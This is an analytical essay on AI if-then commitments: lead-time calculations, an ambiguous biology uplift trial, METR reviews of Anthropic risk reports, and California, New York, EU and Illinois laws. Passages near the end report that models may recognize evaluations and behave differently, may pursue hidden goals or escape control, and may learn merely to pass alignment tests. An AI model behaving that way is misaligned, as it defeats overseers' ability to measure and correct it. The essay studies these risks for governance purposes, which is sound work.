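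If-then commitments fit this model only when they are specific. Sunstein's judges agree on the particular case and differ over the theory. With AI, the reverse can easily happen, because almost everybody accepts that a dangerous model needs adequate protection, but people disagree about what counts as "dangerous" and "adequate". Stix and Maas warned that a sloppy agreement might say that developers should ensure responsible AI development when it ought to specify a certification scheme with named safety tests. The parties would then have hidden their differences about principles without gaining a usable policy.

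They also warned that agreeing early on one policy could cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer a different one. Some critics in 2023 similarly feared that RSPs would crowd out the case for a halt.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented and in arbitrary units. A model with a certain capability would do 500 units of harm if its developer had no safeguards. Safeguards that prevent the harm cost 20, and the developer pays for them only if tests show the capability. The tests cost 1. A pause would also prevent the harm, but would cost 100 whether or not the capability would have arrived. A sceptic puts the chance that it will arrive at 5 percent, and a worried party puts it at 60 percent.

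| | Sceptic | Worried party |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the capability arrives | 5% | 60% |
| Expected harm avoided | 25 | 300 |
| Cost of a pause | 100 | 100 |
| Expected cost of the commitment | 2 | 13 |

The sceptic pays 1 for the tests and has a 5 percent chance of having to pay another 20, so the commitment's expected cost is 2. The same calculation gives 13 for the worried party. Both expect the commitment to avoid far more harm than it costs them, so both sign. The worried party would also accept the pause, but the sceptic would not, because it would cost 100 to avoid an expected harm of 25.

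She, too, prefers the commitment to the pause, since it gives her the same protection for 13 instead of 100. But she would do better with the pause if the safeguards prevented less than about 71 percent of the harm. Karnofsky and others who wanted a halt in 2023 doubted that anyone could have adequate protections ready in time, and this doubt may explain their preference as much as their forecasts do.

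Now suppose a test of a new model gives an ambiguous result and the safeguards are not ready. The commitment requires the developer to wait, and the delay does 100 units of harm. The sceptic now puts the chance that the danger is real at 10 percent, so he expects 50 units of harm if the developer goes ahead. The worried party puts it at 90 percent and expects 450. She wants the delay, but he thinks it would do twice as much harm as it would prevent, so they are back to the disagreement about pausing that the commitment had let them avoid.

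On these figures, the delay is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the danger is more than 20 percent likely. The sceptic is below that level partly because he began at 5 percent and partly because he gave the test result less weight. He treated it as only about twice as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one, which roughly doubled his odds, while the worried party's odds rose sixfold. A sixfold rise would have taken the sceptic from 5 percent to 24 percent, and he would have accepted the delay.

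The two could have prevented this by agreeing beforehand how much each possible test result should count as evidence. That is harder than agreeing on a threshold, and developers got unclear results from real tests in 2025.

### Whether the sceptic would pay

The sceptic can sign in good faith even if he expects never to have to act on the commitment. In the example, he would even have signed an explicit promise to delay, because he thinks the trigger is only 5 percent likely, which makes the expected cost 6. A company that insures houses against floods also expects to pay on few of its policies, but it pays when a flood comes because a court would otherwise make it.

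A developer that has made a voluntary promise faces no such court. The example also overstates the developer's incentive to wait, because both people in it count all of the harm, while most of the harm from a weapon of mass destruction would fall on people outside the company. Suppose the developer expects to bear a fifth of the harm. Even if it thinks the danger is 90 percent likely, its expected loss from going ahead is 90, which is less than the 100 it would lose by waiting.

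A developer can avoid acting on its commitment without openly breaking it by deciding that the model has not reached the threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic gave this problem as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding [itself] to the mast".

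Defenders can reply that a commitment changes what a company does long before the trigger. Karnofsky argued in the Carnegie Endowment primer that a developer could use one to plan, since if it expects the capability in a certain number of years, it knows when its safeguards must be ready and can hire accordingly. Anthropic had said that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 requirements in time. In the example, if the safeguards had been ready when the ambiguous result came in, the sceptic would have kept his promise willingly, since he would have given up at most 20 to avoid an expected harm of 50.

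However, the sceptic is the least likely to have the safeguards ready. Suppose that anyone who waits for the trigger before building them will finish late and pay 120 in total for the safeguards and the delay. The worried party expects waiting to cost her 72, so she builds the safeguards now for 20. The sceptic expects waiting to cost him 6, so he waits. Both signed the same commitment despite their different forecasts, but only the worried party prepares in advance. A better commitment would also specify when work on the safeguards must begin.

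The other reply is to make the promise enforceable while it still seems to require little sacrifice. Transformer argued that companies under competitive pressure would ignore their commitments unless forced to keep them, and cited reports that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests. It called for governments to require companies to write commitments and follow them, but said nobody yet knew enough to put particular thresholds into law. If legislators waited until a model crossed a threshold and then took another 24 months to pass a law, they might be too late.

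The dispute over SB 1047 is evidence that sceptics will not readily accept such a law, even though in theory those who expect its conditions never to be met have little reason to fight it. By the newsletter's account, the bill did roughly what the newsletter was recommending, and many people who doubted the catastrophic risks opposed it anyway. They did not regard a conditional rule as a negligible burden, perhaps because they expected the law to require more than a few tests, or feared that regulators would see danger where there was none.

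### Arguments over the wording

People who set aside their disagreement about the risk can take it up again in a dispute over a commitment's wording. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (2025) describes such a dispute over the trade deal between the United States, Mexico and Canada. The three governments had agreed on rules for how much of a car must come from member countries, but later disagreed about how to calculate the share. The United States lost the case in January 2023. Canada had produced an email from an American official that supported the claim that all three governments had originally understood the rules to use the simpler formula. They disagreed about this calculation even though how to build cars and count their parts was already well understood.

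AI developers' thresholds leave far more room for argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes if-then commitments as a key part of frontier safety frameworks, summarizes the thresholds of about a dozen companies. Amazon's thresholds cover capabilities that could cause "significant harm to the public" if misused, and the company promises not to deploy a model with them publicly without "appropriate" safeguards. Two people with opposite views of the risk could both agree to those terms and still disagree about how they apply to every model reviewed.

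The burden of proof is just as open to dispute. In the worked example, the ambiguous test leads to a delay if the developer must show that its model is safe, but the developer goes ahead if somebody else must show that the model is dangerous. A commitment that does not specify who must prove what leaves the most likely hard case undecided, and the proposals from Bengio and colleagues and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that researchers would not easily agree on the answer.

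Even so, arguing over wording may be better than arguing over the size of the risk. Karnofsky's weapons threshold, for instance, depends on how often novices would succeed with a model's help. Researchers can run experiments that bear on this, but not on the chance that AI ends civilization. The parties can also choose a judge in advance. A reader of the Program on Negotiation article described a contract that charged a builder $250 for each day he was late finishing an extension. It relied on exact plans and an independent inspection to settle whether the work was complete.

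This reply works best for dangers like the builder's extension, where outsiders can write down what completion looks like. It works less well for a model that might pursue its own goals and hide them. In 2023 Hubinger thought nobody yet knew how to test reliably for such a model, and an inspector cannot help much without an agreed test.

### Thresholds that move

A threshold that seemed alarming in advance may seem less so by the time a model reaches it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short essay on LessWrong, imagines a commitment written in 2020 that would have required developers to pause and work out safeguards if a model appeared deceptive or misaligned, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. Models had since done all of these things or come close, so the essay concludes that companies should act as though they had made the commitment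 and pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have fully put them in place. A commenter thought this could be a remedy for the boiling frog problem, in which people fail to notice a danger because it grows gradually.

The list is less damning than it looks, because the writer chose the triggers after seeing which ones models had met. The triggers are also very loose. The phrase "some degree of agentic capabilities" would now describe programs people use every day to book travel and write software, and halting on those grounds alone would probably have been a mistake. People sometimes relax a threshold because they learned that the capability is less dangerous than they feared.

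But developers can give the same explanation every time. Each capability that arrives without a disaster makes the next one seem less dangerous, whether or not it is. An if-then commitment is meant to prevent this by having people decide which capabilities would alarm them before they get used to them.

However, defenders of the commitments did not want them fixed too early. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that companies should publish rough commitments quickly and revise them often, as they do with their products. Mature risk management had taken decades in other industries. He thought the likely alternative to vague, exploratory commitments was to hold off on managing the risks at all. He therefore wanted critics to focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revised their frameworks and whether they resolved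 the open questions they had listed.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the first commitments were vague, but it leaves companies free to raise a threshold as their models approach it. To detect that, critics would have to look at when each threshold moved and in which direction, as well as count the revisions. A company may well have learned something if it raises a threshold long before any of its models comes close and publishes its reasons, but it is probably backing out of its commitment if it raises one in the month when a worrying test result comes in.

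Karnofsky conceded that governments could not revise rules this freely, because every change to a law means a new political battle. Legislators would therefore find it hard to correct a badly chosen threshold, but a developer would also find it harder to get a well-chosen one raised just as its model was about to reach it.

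## 2025: tests for dangerous capabilities give unclear warnings

A threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when a model is getting close to it. Defenders of if-then commitments assumed that researchers could measure a dangerous ability before anyone used it for harm, that tests would show what a model could really do, and that the warning would come early enough for the developer to finish its safeguards. They also assumed that the results would persuade people outside the company, because METR and Karnofsky wanted company practice to grow into rules for everyone.

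A commitment can still help if one of these assumptions fails. A developer that gets a late warning can stop and wait, and one that cannot convince a government that the warning is real can still protect its own model. But stopping to wait is a pause, which companies were expected to find hard to accept, and if nobody outside the company believes the warning, competitors will keep developing their own models.

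In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky wrote that a test can understate or overstate a model's abilities. A model that does badly in testing may do much better once somebody prompts it differently, fine-tunes it or gives it more tools, so he wanted experienced researchers to have time to get the best performance they could from it. A model can also do well because it has memorized similar tasks from its training data, and then fail at a real one. A wider safety margin protects against missed abilities but produces more false alarms.

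He also suggested testing the danger itself by having a human expert play a future AI model and advise novices over Slack. This would show which steps novices find hardest and how much expert advice helps with them. If the advice made little difference, a model with the same knowledge would be less of a threat than assumed in the commitments.

### How long a warning lasts

Anthropic's first policy, with its sixfold safety margin and a new test after each fourfold increase in effective compute, gave enough numbers to estimate the lead time, which is the time between a warning and the arrival of the dangerous capability. Suppose that effective compute grows *g*-fold a year at a steady rate and that the safety margin is *b*-fold. After *t* years, effective compute has grown by a factor of *g* to the power *t*, and the model becomes dangerous when that factor equals *b*. Solving for *t* gives:

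lead time in years = ln *b* / ln *g*

With a sixfold margin and an illustrative growth rate of tenfold a year, the lead time is ln 6 / ln 10, or 0.78 years, a little over nine months.

A developer gets all nine months only if it tests the model just as it crosses the warning threshold. If the model crosses right after a test, and the next test comes after a fourfold increase, only a 1.5-fold margin remains, or about two months by the formula. Anthropic also promised to test at least every three months. If growth were steady and tenfold, the three-month test would come before the fourfold increase and leave about six months.

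| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lead time if found at once | If found three months later | If found after fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 20 months | 17 months | 4 months |
| 10-fold | 9 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 30-fold | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |

Growth is uneven because developers train new models in large separate runs. For example, a run might add 10 units of effective compute a day for 100 days, with the warning threshold at 100 units and the danger at 600. The developer tests the model at 99 units, on about day 10, and finds nothing. It tests again at 396 units, on about day 40, and gets the warning. The model will reach 600 units on day 60, so the developer has 20 days to get its safeguards ready or stop the run.

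Improvements that the testers did not foresee also use up part of the margin. If users later find tools that make a model as capable as one with twice the effective compute, the sixfold margin shrinks to threefold, and the nine months shrink to less than six.

These are short times for building safeguards. Luca Righetti, who studies biological risks from AI, wrote for METR (2026) that teams of software engineers had probably spent months developing recent classifiers, the filters that block dangerous chemical and biological requests. A company that started work on the day of the warning might finish within nine months but probably not within two.

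Nine months of warning is even less adequate for making laws. In a hypothetical published in Transformer, legislators took 24 months to pass a law after a model crossed a threshold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer would need a hundredfold margin to get two years of warning, or a 400-fold margin if it also had to allow for a late test. Even with the hundredfold margin, the alarm would go off for models with a hundredth of the effective compute that makes them dangerous. Most people would probably regard that as a false alarm, and companies could easily argue for a higher threshold. To use a nine-month warning, a government needs to have the law in place before the warning comes.

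### Models outgrow the easy tests

The easy tests of 2024 were useful only as long as models did badly on them, and by early 2025 the best models were doing well. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to Righetti's METR essay.

Passing a test for dangerous capabilities is weaker evidence of danger when more harmless models pass it too. Suppose a dangerous model would certainly pass. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by ten if one in ten harmless models passes, but by only about 1.1 if nine in ten do. A failure would still be reassuring, but the best models now pass.

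Karnofsky predicted this in December 2024, when he wrote that as models improved, easy evaluations would provide neither reassurance nor clear signs of danger. As a remedy, he proposed the limit eval, a test that someone could in principle run and use within about a year. That is longer than the nine-month lead time in the example above, so a developer that waited for a warning before designing such a test could get the result after the danger had arrived.

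Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But it did not think the results strongly showed that the risk was high, either. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution and looked for better evidence.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Part of that search was a wet-lab trial, in which people handle real biological material. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic described the trial it supported as extensive but did not name it. The closest public match was published on 18 February. Its researchers thanked Anthropic employees for help with design and operations, and received some of their funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs. It may be a different trial, because Karnofsky was still describing the results as forthcoming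 on 24 February.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received training only in laboratory safety and, before the random assignment, in how to use AI models in general. They had to work out for themselves which methods and materials they needed.

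The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together represent the central steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to mean anything. The result surprised many experts. Specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had forecast that 27 percent would complete all three with AI and 12 percent without it.

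Other results favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent in the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants, but reached it among the 128 who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The estimate ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

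Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. In the assembly task, the models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, mistakes that novices would have had difficulty noticing. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model.

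This result does not prove that the models were safe. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent, but so few people finished the three tasks that the study had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. They warned against using the results to estimate the worst case, since users would get better at working with AI and other people would build better tools around it.

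The result does not settle whether a model had crossed Karnofsky's 10 percent threshold. The AI group's 5.2 percent was below that figure, but participants had at most 156 hours, compared with six months for his imagined novice, and they could not study at home. In other ways the trial was easier than his scenario, because the laboratory already had its equipment and materials, the researchers simplified some of the tasks, and nobody had to combine the steps into a finished weapon. The trial does not show how much each of these differences affected the result.

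By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent and roughly quadrupled their odds of a correct answer. Novices with AI often performed nearly as well as experts or better. The exception was a long virology exercise in which novices with and without AI all received the key scientific paper and did about equally well. A developer that relied on this study would worry much more than one that relied on the laboratory trial. The trial is better evidence about novices' ability to do hands-on work, but the computer-based study may be better evidence about knowledge that a skilled accomplice could use.

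### Results that arrive late

The models in the trial were the best available when it began, and participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those came out in August. In its essay, METR counted four frontier model launches during the trial. By the time the paper appeared, nearly eight months after the first session, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave this delay as one reason the evidence remained ambiguous.

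In the illustrative calculation, a model that reached the warning threshold on the first day of the trial would have become dangerous a little over nine months later. A government that waited for the published result would have had less than two months left. People at the companies may have learned the result sooner, but the public and most legislators did not.

Preparing the trial took much longer than running it. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote in his METR essay that the work needed a team of four for more than a year. He thought the shortage of people able to run such studies was a bigger obstacle than the $1.9 million cost, which was less than the estimated cost of one leading set of biology questions. He proposed running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that companies run on each model. Most of the cost of a trial is fixed, so including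 another model adds little to it.

At tenfold yearly growth, effective compute roughly triples in six months, so this schedule would fit inside a sixfold margin. A model that crossed the warning threshold just after one trial began would be in the next trial six months later, and an eight-week trial would end about six weeks before the danger arrived. Righetti added the condition that the company must be able to reverse its decision. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back weights people have already downloaded.

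Trials can at least bring opinions closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about biological risk, then showed them the trial's results and one another's predictions. Their estimates moved into a notably narrower range. They also predicted that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double. This is modest evidence that measurement could replace arguments about the size of the risk. But the forecasters had also seen each other's answers, and their job was to weigh evidence. Legislators with many other concerns may be harder to persuade. This trial's result also led several people to worry somewhat less.

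### The grey zone

Karnofsky uses the term "grey zone" for the period in which a developer can no longer show that a model's risk is low but cannot show convincingly that it is high. Anthropic calls it a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, the company entered it by May 2025 and, despite the trial, was still there nine months later, the same length as the entire lead time in the example.

He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" early enough that companies stopping there would not already have put everyone at serious risk, yet late enough that a campaign for global action could realistically succeed. Karnofsky, who had worked on METR's 2023 proposal, came to believe that its exception for developers with reckless rivals had expected too much from capability evaluations, or from policymakers' willingness to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe.

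Karnofsky expects a large gap between the point where the argument for low risk fails and the point where the evidence of high risk becomes convincing. If models need a hundred times as much effective compute to cross that gap, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing it takes two years. A company that stopped development at the first point would pause for those two years while its competitors and most governments saw no compelling reason to join it. If it waited until the second point, it might spend the same two years selling a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

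Better science could narrow this gap. A larger trial with more skilled participants would have been more likely to distinguish a useless assistant from a dangerous one. But part of the gap comes from the standard of proof rather than the tests. Under the burden of proof that Bengio and colleagues proposed, a company in the grey zone has already failed to meet it, so the same data would be enough to require action. Governments had not adopted such a rule, so anyone who wanted them to restrain the whole industry had to show that the danger was real.

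This undermines the 2023 compromise, in which people who disagreed about the size of the risk were supposed to agree in advance on what evidence would settle the matter. When the evidence came, those who had been worried could reasonably point to the failure of the old reassurances, while sceptics could just as reasonably point to the laboratory result.

### Doubts about AI research and misalignment

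Biological capabilities are relatively easy to test because researchers can describe the task and watch people attempt it. The commitments also had to cover models that might automate AI research, which could make further progress too fast to control, and models that might pursue goals of their own. From February 2026, Anthropic published regular risk reports on these dangers, and METR reviewed parts of them.

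In May, in its original review of the first report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously tried had failed, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without writing harder tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and because the results fitted the general trend. These are reasonable grounds for a judgement, but they would give little protection against a model that departed from the trend.

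Anthropic's next report came out in August. A blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company had raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company had kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models now scored too well for the tests to tell them apart.

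METR published its assessment of the misalignment estimate on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

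The review was fairly light, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their doubts therefore come from finding the company's own best argument weak, not from uncovering hidden misbehaviour.

The review matters for if-then commitments because the argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities gets weaker with every new model. A developer relying on this argument needs to know when those limits disappear, but METR had found in June that its hardest tasks could no longer establish an upper limit. Models can also recognize when they are being tested and behave differently, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes.

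For a second pair of assessments, which METR published on 5 November, Anthropic gave it much better access, including a private version of the August report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Almost four months had passed since that date, enough time for effective compute to double if it grows tenfold a year. Specialists with access to confidential data still could not say for certain whether the models had crossed the threshold.

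The public could not check the reasoning, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing the details of how AI speeds up research could hasten the acceleration that the threshold is meant to catch. But redaction also means that legislators would receive a warning about automated research largely as someone's opinion.

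Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September that the field was in too much of a hurry to verify companies' claims. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thought companies' claims about such risks were too general to prove or disprove. She wanted outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that scientists with no stake in the companies could draw their own conclusions.

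Her proposal would help more with persuasion than with lead time, because investigators need months to gather evidence and negotiate redactions, and other scientists then need time to examine the evidence. The proposal could still shorten the grey zone if this work led to accepted methods that evaluators could apply quickly to the next model.

### What precaution achieved

Defenders of if-then commitments can point out that the biology threshold led to action even though the tests were unclear. Anthropic says that its policy led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers, and that it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost. Some other companies have built similar defences against biological weapons. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models this resistant to misuse without something very much like the policy. Many teams had to cooperate, including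 some with other priorities, and the published commitment gave them a common goal. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, but he sees it as proof that a policy can make a company do this kind of work.

In his METR essay, Righetti similarly argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because a filter improves with use. Engineers can find its weaknesses and reduce the number of harmless scientific questions it blocks. By the time a trial gives a clear warning, the company should have a tested system ready to switch on. This approach relies much less on lead time because the company does most of the work before the warning.

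Acting on an unclear warning works when a false alarm does little harm. In the invented example of the sceptic and the worried party, a delay made sense only if the danger was more than 20 percent likely. Using safeguards that are already available is a fifth as burdensome as the delay, so it makes sense above 4 percent. An ambiguous test can easily leave the probability between 4 and 20 percent. A developer that acted on these figures would switch on its filters and continue development, which is broadly what Anthropic did in 2025.

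Precautions can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the company's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers. The company's safeguards were weaker than it believed during those months, and it revised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. An if-then commitment therefore needs reliable tests of the safeguards as well as of the model.

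## 2024 to 2026: how much of the commitments became law

Anthropic could not make its competitors switch on filters like its own. Defenders of if-then commitments expected governments to require such measures eventually, by turning company promises into rules. In his Carnegie Endowment primer of September 2024, Karnofsky sketched how this might happen.

In the first one to two years, more companies would publish commitments, and governments and civil society groups might too. Government AI safety institutes could advise on thresholds and the safeguards to go with them. Companies that already had policies would find out which procedures worked. Standards and outside audits would come next, and then, perhaps after two years or so, regulations based on what had proved practical.

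Karnofsky offered this only as an example of how events might go. He thought it was probably too early to require particular commitments, though governments could encourage companies to write their own. He also thought that, in the end, developers should face stricter rules than they would choose for themselves.

The rules came sooner than Karnofsky had suggested, and in a different order. The European Union published its version ten months after the primer, and California enacted a law two months after that. Audits, which he had expected before regulation, came last. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require them, but they do not begin until 2028.

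### What the companies promised in Seoul

The first part of the sketch was already under way when he wrote. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks in time for the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company was to take advice from trusted parties, such as its home government, in defining thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. It was also to give examples of intolerable situations and explain how its safeguards would keep the risk below the thresholds. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below them.

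This is a conditional halt on development as well as release. But each company would judge for itself whether the remaining risk was below its threshold, and no government could enforce the promise.

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published relatively detailed frameworks by the time of the primer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* later summarized the thresholds of about a dozen companies, so voluntary commitments did grow, as Karnofsky had expected.

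The three early frameworks all provided for stopping, but in different ways. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower. Anthropic promised to pause as needed to meet its safeguard requirements. Google DeepMind would either put work on hold or take other steps, such as running more precise warning tests, and would choose safeguards for each capability level case by case. Legislators who wanted to copy industry practice would have found agreement that a company might have to stop, but no shared rule for when it should.

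### Five attempts to write the rules

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that developers can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Newsom signed a milder California bill, SB 53, that September. New York's RAISE Act passed in June 2025, but the legislature replaced its text in 2026 under an agreement with the governor. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

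The table gives both versions of the New York law, because they differ on the question of a halt.

| | Published framework | Thresholds | Required safeguards | Outside audit | Incident reports | Halt if safeguards are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | "Unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Ability to shut the model down; other reasonable safeguards | Yearly | 72 hours | No release or commercial use at unreasonable risk |
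| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Summary, if necessary; full text to regulator | Developer's own risk tiers | Detailed security list, with substitutes allowed | Outside model tests, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days | Yes, by the developer's own criteria |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Developer's own | None named | No | 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE, as passed in 2025 | Yes | "Unreasonable risk" of critical harm | "Appropriate" safeguards | No | 72 hours | No deployment at unreasonable risk |
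| New York RAISE, final text | Yes | Developer's own | None named | No | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Probably the developer's own | Probably none named | Yearly from 2028 | 72 hours | Probably not |

The Illinois entries marked "probably" are inferred from the other two states' laws, on which the Illinois law is based. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three states use the "same core regulatory template", which Illinois follows closely, with a few additions.

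### A duty to have a framework and follow it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) provides the template. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework.

The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company defines thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, how it applies safeguards based on its assessments, and how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction,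 carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

These are recognizably the parts of an if-then commitment, except that the law does not require a delay. The company has to describe how it reviews its safeguards before a release, but the law does not specify what it must do if they are inadequate.

The legislature acknowledged the source of the idea in its findings, which describe voluntary frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already established, and cite inconsistent reporting as a reason to make them mandatory. New York's final text repeats this finding almost word for word. This is strong evidence, at least from the documents themselves, that company policies could become a template for legislation.

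SB 53 also makes some voluntary promises enforceable. If a company's framework commits it to wait for safeguards and it releases a model anyway, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company covered by the law's main duties earns more than that in a day. A single fine would give a developer little financial reason to wait if waiting meant losing months of sales, though the developer might worry more about its reputation.

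The company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and justify it. As written, the law seems to let a developer remove a promise to wait, release its model within those 30 days, and only then publish and explain the change. Critics checking whether companies move thresholds just before a model reaches them would at least have a dated public record, but they might see it only after the release.

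Enforcement also gives companies a reason to make their promises less precise. An attorney general can easily show that a developer broke a promise not to release a model that passed a named test, but showing that the developer failed to apply "appropriate" safeguards is much harder. A law that penalizes broken promises without setting a minimum standard for them may therefore encourage the vagueness that critics complained about in 2023.

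Other parts of SB 53 make it harder for a company to hide a danger. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. They may not punish employees responsible for safety who warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger. The largest developers must also send summaries of their assessments of the risk from using models internally to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries matter because some of the dangers in the early commitments, such as automated AI research, could arise before a company sells the model.

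### How California and New York dropped the halt

The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed, would have gone further. It would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm. It would also have barred the developer from using such a model, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year from 2026.

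According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill would also have required developers to have safety protocols and a way to shut the model down before they began training, and then to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before release. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, adds that the protocols would have had to set out the conditions for a full shutdown. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also lists incident reports within 72 hours and a new regulatory board.

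This was a conditional halt written into a bill, although its trigger was a general legal standard rather than a tested capability. The bill reached Newsom's desk in the same month that Karnofsky published his primer. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener, which omitted the earlier bill's ban on risky releases and its compulsory audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

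A single New York law went through much of the same history. The version passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying a model and barred deployment that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The ban covered a developer's own use of the model but not training or evaluation, so a developer could have kept improving a model it was not allowed to deploy.

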